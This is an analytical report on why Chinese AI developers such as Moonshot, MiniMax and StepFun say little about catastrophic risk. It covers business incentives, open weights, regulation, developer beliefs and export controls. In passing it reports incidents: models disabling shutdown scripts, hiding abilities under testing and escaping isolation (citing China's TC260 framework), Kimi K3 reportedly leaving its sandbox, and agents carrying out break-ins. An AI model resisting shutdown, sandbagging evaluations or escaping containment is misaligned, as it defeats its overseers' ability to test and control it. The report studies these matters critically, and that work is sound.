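There are too few companies to measure how much outside investment affects whether a company stays silent. Of the six that relied on outside investors, three made public commitments or warnings, and the other three have mostly stayed silent, if we count Moonshot among them. The six aren't a random sample, since the two American companies were included because they speak about the dangers. Even if the sample were random, three silent companies out of six would be compatible with a true rate of silence anywhere from 12% to 88%. DeepSeek is the only company in the comparison that didn't rely on outside investors,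 so there is no useful rate for such companies to compare with. The companies also differ in country, size, products and founders, and any of these could matter more than who owns the shares.

### The excuse of being behind

A founder might instead think that catastrophic risk is other companies' responsibility. Dangerous abilities should appear first in the most capable models, and for most of their history the three companies have been behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a leading company's model turns out to be dangerous, the followers will hear about it before they can build anything similar. Until then, a small company can reasonably spend its time catching up.

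This reasoning has some merit. DeepSeek made a version of it official policy by requiring fewer checks for a model weaker than the best open one. A follower can also reuse tests that the leaders have developed, so its safety work takes fewer resources. A week after K3's launch, Semafor judged that Chinese open models didn't yet seem capable enough to do much damage.

But a company that is behind still has to test its models for safety, even if it has reason to expect them to pass. Shakeel Hashim made this point in Transformer about DeepSeek's V3.2, which he thought was probably not dangerous. He argued that a developer must find out whether a model crosses a dangerous threshold before releasing its weights.

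The danger also depends on what a model can do, whatever its rank. Suppose a model needs to score 60 on some test before it can guide a gang through an attack on a hospital. The leading closed model scores 80 and a new open one scores 65, so both are capable enough. The open model is more useful to the gang despite its lower score, because nobody can cut off access to a model the gang has downloaded.

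Moonshot also has less of an excuse now to leave the frontier's problems to others, because it tells customers it has reached the frontier. At K3's launch, it wrote that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it claimed "frontier-level performance" in the same sentence. The British and American testers found K3 well behind in hacking, but three months later K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models.

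MiniMax and StepFun can still use this excuse, but perhaps not for long. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A gap that short leaves little time to hire people, write a policy and build tests.

### What open weights are worth to them

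Moonshot kept its early Kimi models closed and started publishing model weights after DeepSeek won attention for its cheap open models in early 2025. The change suited Moonshot, which had too few chips. Hosting companies run the published models on their own machines, which Chan says lets Moonshot use "all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Moonshot also still sells its own subscriptions and model access.

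Openness also attracts customers who would be wary of sending their data to a Chinese company, and low prices attract others. Brian Armstrong, who runs the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that steering staff to cheaper models, including Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, had nearly halved the company's spending on AI. For some buyers, fewer safeguards are also an advantage. The site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

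Such a company has a lot to lose from rules on open release. If a government banned publishing the weights of very capable models, OpenAI would lose little, because it already keeps its best models closed. Moonshot would lose the free use of other companies' computers and much of its appeal to developers. Its founder therefore has a reason not to say that open weights could help someone build a pathogen, since a legislator could quote him in support of a ban.

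In July 2025, the day after Moonshot released K2, OpenAI indefinitely delayed its own planned open model, and Altman said it needed more safety tests. OpenAI could wait because it was earning its money from other models.

The dates are a problem for this explanation. Moonshot still kept its models closed when Yang gave his interview in February 2024, so he wasn't protecting an open-weight business when he left danger out of his account of AGI. StepFun doesn't fit this explanation well either. It publishes weights, but its strategy relies heavily on putting models into phones and cars, and by June 2026 its models were running on more than 42 million devices. Rules on open release would probably hurt StepFun less than Moonshot, yet StepFun has said less about the risks.

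Moonshot then publicly named a danger of open weights, which it should have avoided if funding and competition explain the silence. It may have been protecting its business. By promising not to push past the frontier of hacking ability, it could appear responsible while keeping the right to publish nearly everything it is likely to build. On that reading, a company with an open-weight business stays quiet until somebody threatens to regulate it, then offers a narrow limit. That fits the timing in October, but unless Moonshot had advance notice, it must have begun removing the data before it knew what the government would propose.

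### The charge against the American companies

Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to warn about danger. Both companies make their money from closed models, and cheap open models from China threaten that income. Warnings could persuade governments to restrict those rivals, and a slower pace at the frontier could help the leaders protect their position. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to K3 by writing that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

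Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to ask for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also think the companies' worries are genuine. Loke thinks they have both some safety concerns and some commercial anxiety.

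The charge is convincing about the timing and emphasis of the warnings. A company that worries about every powerful model but lobbies hardest against its cheapest competitors deserves suspicion. The charge is much weaker as an explanation of why the warnings exist at all. Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, over a year and a half before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models a serious threat to their sales. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or postponed some of their own training, which lost them time against the same rivals.

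A commercial motive wouldn't make the American companies' warnings about open models false. The way to check those warnings is to test the models, as the British and American institutes did with K3. Their result was less alarming than the strongest warnings, but more worrying than one would guess from Moonshot's silence.

The two charges combine into one theory, that companies leading with closed models gain from talking about danger while companies following with open models gain from keeping quiet. The theory fits OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun fairly well, but Zhipu and DeepSeek fit it less well. They are also followers with open models, and they face the same American rivals and chip shortage as the three start-ups. Yet Zhipu signed at Seoul, and DeepSeek now has a policy that covers loss of control.

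## Whether politics, regulation or belief explain it

Commercial pressure doesn't explain why Zhipu and DeepSeek have said more about catastrophic risk than Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. Other possible explanations are Chinese politics, Chinese rules on AI, what developers believe, and what they think of the Americans who give the warnings. These have a similar problem, because all five companies work in the same country under the same rules. They may explain why Chinese companies in general say little about the risk, but they are less help in explaining why some say more than others.

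### What researchers told foreign visitors

At the end of April 2026, a group of AI writers and researchers, nearly all of them foreign, began a nine-day tour of China's main laboratories. Afra Wang was the only member who had grown up in China. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang (2026) recalls that Yang, Yan and DeepSeek's Liang had all publicly claimed to be building AGI. When the visitors asked researchers about AGI, they kept hearing the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself", which Wang called "the wisdom of what not to say".

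She thinks the answer reflects an unwritten social contract. In Silicon Valley, she argues, the industry decides what the future should look like, whereas in China the state decides and companies build it. In her view, questions about jobs, inequality or the meaning of human life are therefore left to the state and the academic institutions it funds, and a researcher who speculates about them to a foreign interviewer takes a risk and gains nothing.

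Nathan Lambert, who was on the same trip, gives a similar account in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. His questions about long-term social risks and how models ought to behave simply confused researchers, to whom they seemed a "category error" because their job was to build the best model. Lambert first attributed this to humility, but on 7 May he corrected himself, adding that the researchers had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs, but whose identity is unconfirmed, commented that staff may have hidden the rivalry between companies from a visitor, and that an engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm broader thinking.

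Wang and Lambert were mostly in the same rooms for the same nine days, so their accounts are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, written by another member of the group, warns that the people they met were trying hard to make a good impression. The topics the visitors say people avoided were also mostly jobs, economics and morals. A researcher could avoid the politics of unemployment and still be willing to discuss whether an agent will obey an order to stop.

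According to Lingua Sinica, technicians at Moonshot argued to the visiting Western AI experts that AI safety research was "overrated". If they had wanted to say nothing anyone could hold against them, a vague promise to take safety seriously would have been much safer. So caution can't be the whole explanation for Moonshot, at least among its technical staff.

Wang's account also implies that people will be franker with a Chinese audience than with a foreign one. The limited evidence fits this. Yang spoke of a threat to humanity in front of colleagues in Beijing, and Yan reportedly admitted to a Chinese host that he feared models that surpass people. Neither is known to have said anything similar to a foreigner. But these are only two remarks, and Yan's British interviewer was an investor in his company and had other things to ask about.

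### What the state has said about losing control

Chinese officials have written about the dangers of AGI in some detail, so the subject is presumably not forbidden. TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the framework, which came out in September 2025 and covers nearly thirty risks. One is that extremists could learn from AI systems how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the framework recommends keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. Another is that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. On loss of control, the framework calls for people to make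 the final decision at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further, warning in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. One of its five governing principles is about preventing loss of control. The framework also describes cases from industry reports in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. This is more specific than anything Yang, Yan, Jiang or Yin is known to have said.

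TC260 is not the only state-linked body to discuss the risks of AI. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed AI laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, have been among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that an expert at a leading national security think tank has warned that people could lose control of AI. In August 2026 a Tsinghua University centre released a podcast episode named after Moonshot's model, Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), on the governance problems that increasingly powerful open models create. The commerce ministry has given keeping AI "under human control" as a reason for its draft export controls, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

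A founder who mentioned loss of control would therefore be repeating what his regulator has published. This rules out a simple taboo, at least since September 2025. It doesn't rule out Wang's explanation, because most of these speakers work for the state or for institutions close to it. The social contract she describes allows them to discuss the fate of humanity but doesn't allow the founder of a start-up to do so. DeepSeek is a better test of her explanation because it is a private company, and it now has a policy that covers loss of control. Yang is another, since he raised the threat to humanity on stage and is not known to have suffered for it.

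Speakers may be less cautious about naming the danger than about what they conclude from it. TC260 recognises catastrophic risks, but in the same passage it makes promoting AI innovation and development its first priority. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Naming a danger and promising to manage it fits that policy, but saying that China should slow down because of it does not. In his speech at AGI-Next, Yang named the threat and then argued for carrying on, which fits the policy well. A founder who called for a pause and kept his standing with officials would be evidence against this version of the explanation, but no founder is known to have called for one.

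It isn't yet clear whether Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun helped to write version 3.0. TC260 says only that companies, research institutes and specialist bodies took part. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements for version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei. The list of contributors to 3.0 is worth checking for all three start-ups, because one that took part could hardly claim not to know about the subject.

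### What the rules require of a public chatbot

Unlike the frameworks, which are advisory, the rules on chatbots are law. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China has had to assess the service's security and file it with the regulator, the CAC, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. The company tests its own model, largely with a bank of questions about forbidden content, which the regulator's standards require. It sends the results to the regulator's local office, whose staff can also question the model. If the regulator accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public register.

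A company that fails the filing can't sell its product to the Chinese public, so this work comes before any other safety work. But the filing mostly covers what a model tells users in China. A model that refuses to discuss forbidden history but can break into a hospital's network could do well on most of the questions. Companies don't have to file a model that they use only internally or offer only abroad, and the filing doesn't test what someone could do with the published weights after retraining them.

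People who stress the difference between Chinese and Western ideas of safety have a good point here. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (July 2025) argues that the two differ fundamentally and are not converging. It predates versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, so its account of what officials discuss is now somewhat out of date, though its account of what companies must do is less so. Sheehan and Singer see more convergence, but they agree that control over political content has been the main reason for China's binding rules.

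Regulation can therefore explain why a small company would have its few safety staff test for forbidden speech. It explains less well what the companies publish. The rules require work on content safety, but neither the benchmarks for Moonshot's K2.5 nor the launch post for K3 covers it, and the tests of K2 went well beyond it. Moonshot leaves most of its compliance work out of its releases, presumably because the developers who read them care about coding.

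The rules also leave companies plenty of room to do more. Zhipu, Tencent and DeepSeek have to file their chatbots with the same regulator, and all three have taken steps to address dangerous abilities. Companies differ even on political content, where the rules are strict. Lingua Sinica found that models from Moonshot and Zhipu discussed sensitive subjects such as human rights more willingly than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and suggests that company culture may matter more here than the regulator. If so, culture probably matters even more where there are no binding rules.

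Regulation could also encourage silence in a subtler way. A founder who expects the state to tell him which abilities to test for may see little reason to choose his own tests now, since he might have to replace them within a year. TC260 turns its frameworks into standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0 it released a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Ding and Anderson report that in early November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

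That would be a sensible way to save work, but a risky one for a company that can't recall the weights it has released. Yet companies seem to treat the wait as an opportunity. One conversation on the trip suggested that the regulator was fairly hands-off for the time being. Lingua Sinica reports that the industry's working assumption seemed to be that each company should do as much as it can before it feels "a tap on the shoulder".

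### What developers believe

People at the three companies may say little about catastrophe because they don't expect one, or don't expect it soon. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, made part of this case in a late 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He said that Chinese companies and policymakers talk much less than Americans about when AGI will arrive or what the finish line would be, and that entrepreneurs care more about useful products, profit and technological self-reliance. He also pointed out that the government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, a blueprint for using AI throughout the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

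The interview's host summarised Tse as saying that the Chinese AI community also cares less about recursive self-improvement, but that is wrong about these three companies. Yang has predicted models that evolve on their own, Yan wants an AI that does research, Jiang forecast agents that improve through self-evolution, and StepFun measures how well its models do AI development work. Tse's remark about timelines fits the companies better. Yang described AGI as a process without a finish line, and Yan mentioned 2027 but attributed the date to other people in the industry.

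Wang, drawing on the work of the writer Zilan Qian, also contrasts Silicon Valley's vision of AI building better AI in a loop with Chinese thinking, which leans towards intelligence that has to work in the physical world, in factories, hospitals and cars. If AI is a tool that people install somewhere, the natural worry is whether it works properly. This explanation fits StepFun fairly well, given Jiang's interest in robots and Yin's in devices, but it fits Moonshot poorly because Moonshot's agents do nearly all their work in software.

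The best direct evidence about belief comes from Moonshot's staff. Besides calling safety research overrated, the technicians told Lingua Sinica that the company's shortage of computing power left little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in its models. One was more concerned about jobs than about existential risk, and defined AGI as the point at which AI could do his job as well as he could.

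The remark about computing power could mean that Moonshot can't spare chips for such research, which is the commercial explanation again. It could also mean that a company with so few chips won't build anything superintelligent and so doesn't need the research. That argument was easier to defend in spring 2026 than it is now. Moonshot released K3 about two months later and K3.1 Pro in October, and K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models in hacking. The shortage of chips slowed Moonshot down but didn't keep it far from the frontier.

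Staff at Chinese laboratories do care about some kinds of safety. A developer who trained agents for one of the companies on the tour said the main challenge was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The team had built its own internal safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. Lingua Sinica doesn't identify the company. The tour included Moonshot and MiniMax, along with DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and others, so the developer may have worked for one of the three companies this report covers. The team was dealing privately with a small control problem that its employer may never have mentioned in a release.

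The common belief seems to be that present faults deserve attention but future catastrophes do not yet. Moonshot's public record fits this fairly well. It warned that K3 oversteps, which users would notice, and it limited hacking ability, which was already a problem for the industry by October. It has set no limit for biological weapons or for agents that resist shutdown. If Moonshot staff began publishing on those subjects without a new incident or rule to prompt them, this explanation would look much weaker.

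No survey found for this report covers staff at the three companies, so surveys are of limited help. Tse mentions a survey of the Chinese public, taken after ChatGPT's release, in which respondents thought AGI could pose an existential risk but still wanted it developed because they considered the risk largely controllable. Yang made a similar argument at AGI-Next. A more recent survey found that about 80% of students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Tse connects such optimism with the experience of rising living standards. He said that in his parents' lifetime, income per person in China rose more than 140-fold, and extreme poverty fell from about 88% in the early 1980s to almost nothing.

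Someone who has watched that happen has good reason to expect more from technology than someone whose town lost its factory. But the public's optimism can only show that Yang's views are ordinary in China, not where he got them. It also poorly explains the differences between companies, since Zhipu's and DeepSeek's founders grew up in the same country over much the same decades.

Tse's organization, Concordia, helps companies write safety frameworks, and he has argued publicly that China takes AI safety seriously. He knows the companies better than most outsiders do, but he also has some reason to describe them favorably. His statement that they pay less attention to AGI timelines is more credible because it does not obviously help his case.

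### Distrust of American warnings

Dong Ting (2025) gives a political reason to be wary of talk about existential risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which a Tsinghua University research centre republished, Dong argues that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is the greatest, so governments and companies compete to define it. According to Dong, American talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each stress the safety problems they are good at solving.

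Dong still says that safeguards, technical research and emergency plans are essential however people define the risk. Dong also applies the argument to China as well as to Americans, describing China's phrase that AI safety is a global public good as a challenge to Western dominance. The same reasoning applies to the three start-ups. Yan says that the thing to fear is a monopoly on AI, which MiniMax's open models are supposed to prevent. Moonshot defines unacceptable hacking ability as anything beyond the absolute frontier, a line its own models haven't crossed.

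American policy has given Chinese developers other reasons for distrust. Washington restricts the chips they can buy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL. In version 3.0 of the framework, the Chinese state committee TC260 lists the use of export controls to cut off AI supply chains as a risk, in the same chapter as models that refuse to shut down.

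Americans have also claimed that Moonshot copied Kimi K3 from American models, though it isn't clear whether this is true. Copying a closed model usually means distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If Moonshot did this, it would matter for safety as well as ownership, since a copy can pick up skills without the filters that the original's developer runs on its servers. But to people in Beijing, a company that accuses a cheaper rival of theft and also calls that rival's openness dangerous may seem to be making the same complaint in two ways. The claims can't explain anything Yang or Yan left out before K3 existed.

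The people who build the models show little sign of deep distrust. Interconnects reports that the hostile tone of the American debate about China hadn't reached the researchers. Most developers Lambert met were devoted to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Wang noticed that when DeepSeek released its V4 model, people online were instead studying the 245-page safety and capability report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model they couldn't use. A team that borrows from METR evidently thinks it can learn about safety from Americans.

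State newspapers attacked the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Joining in would have been easy and popular for a suspicious founder, and without political risk, but Yang, Yan, Jiang and Yin aren't known to have done so. The founders could still be more suspicious than their staff. However, distrust explains criticism of the warnings better than silence about them, and the criticism has come from newspapers, officials and scholars.

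### Whether the export draft led Moonshot to remove cyber data

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) counts 23 of them as AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Eight days later Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber material from K3.1 Pro's training.

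Moonshot's recent cut in hacking ability is harder to explain as obedience to the state than Alibaba's or Tencent's. Ding and Anderson describe all three cuts as following the proposal. Alibaba could have reacted quickly, since a company can decide overnight to keep a model's weights to itself, and Tencent had some weeks to react before it published Hy4 in November. Moonshot's measure takes longer, because a developer has to remove the data before it trains the model.

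| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 23 July | British and American institutes publish their hacking tests of K3 |
| 6 August | Frontier Security announces that K3 left its sandbox |
| September | TC260 publishes version 3.0; Zhipu and Concordia suggest filtering training data |
| 16 October | The ministries publish the draft export controls |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro |
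| 5 November | Moonshot releases K3.1 Pro's weights |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as K3, which would have shortened the work but still left a lot to do. Moonshot says it used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning than before, on hundreds of kinds of task at once. According to The News International, it also removed cyber material from mid-training, which comes before reinforcement learning, so it would have had to repeat both stages to make that change late. If the two stages took four weeks and testing took another, to use invented figures, Moonshot would have had to choose its data by 19 September, almost four weeks before the draft appeared.

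The published draft almost certainly came too late to cause the removal. The unfiltered version did exist, and Moonshot could have trained it first and planned to release it until it saw the draft. But that would have left only eight days to rerun mid-training and a large programme of reinforcement learning, test the result and prepare a launch. A private warning could have come in time, since officials may discuss a draft with large companies before they publish it, but no evidence of one has turned up.

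More than a year before K3.1 Pro, TC260 recommended in version 2.0 of the framework that developers leave sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. Moonshot used this method on hacking and is not known to have used it on any of those subjects. If it had been following the state's advice, it should have covered biology early on. A limit on hacking alone looks more like a response to the summer's tests of K3 and the break-ins by American agents.

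Moonshot also had time to respond to those events. About three months passed between the British and American tests and the launch of K3.1 Pro, long enough to notice a problem, find the cyber material and train without it. In September Zhipu and Concordia publicly recommended the method. Earlier tests and incidents therefore seem to explain the removal better than the draft does, though this is an inference from dates and subject matter. Moonshot hasn't been shown to have acted for any of these reasons, and its staff may simply have been alarmed by what an early version could do.

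The draft may still explain why Moonshot said so much about the removal. Removing data, publishing a comparison and announcing a limit are separate decisions, and a company can make the last two in a week. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out why the draft would matter to Moonshot. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

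- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models are thought to have used
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten by measures such as performance, usage or safety

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and K3.1 Pro is about the same size, so Moonshot's best models exceed the second threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry says it is worried that malicious groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. A developer that wants permission to publish a very large model therefore has a reason to show that it has already made the model worse at such attacks.

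As ChinaTalk points out, the draft also gives companies a reason to publish a large model's weights before the rule takes effect, because it would not cover open technology that is already public. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights while the ministries were still collecting comments. In the meantime, the ministries require exporters to register any technology on the draft list. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. MiniMax has said that it registered some of its models. It isn't clear whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro.

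StepFun launched Step 5 more than six weeks after the draft appeared and promoted cybersecurity as one of the abilities it had extended, which suggests that the draft hadn't made developers generally nervous about hacking ability. Step 5 has about 600 billion parameters, well below the threshold that K3.1 Pro passes, so StepFun may have thought that the licensing rules for large models didn't apply to it. But the separate restriction on tools for finding software flaws has no such threshold in the published accounts, and StepFun still advertised the ability.
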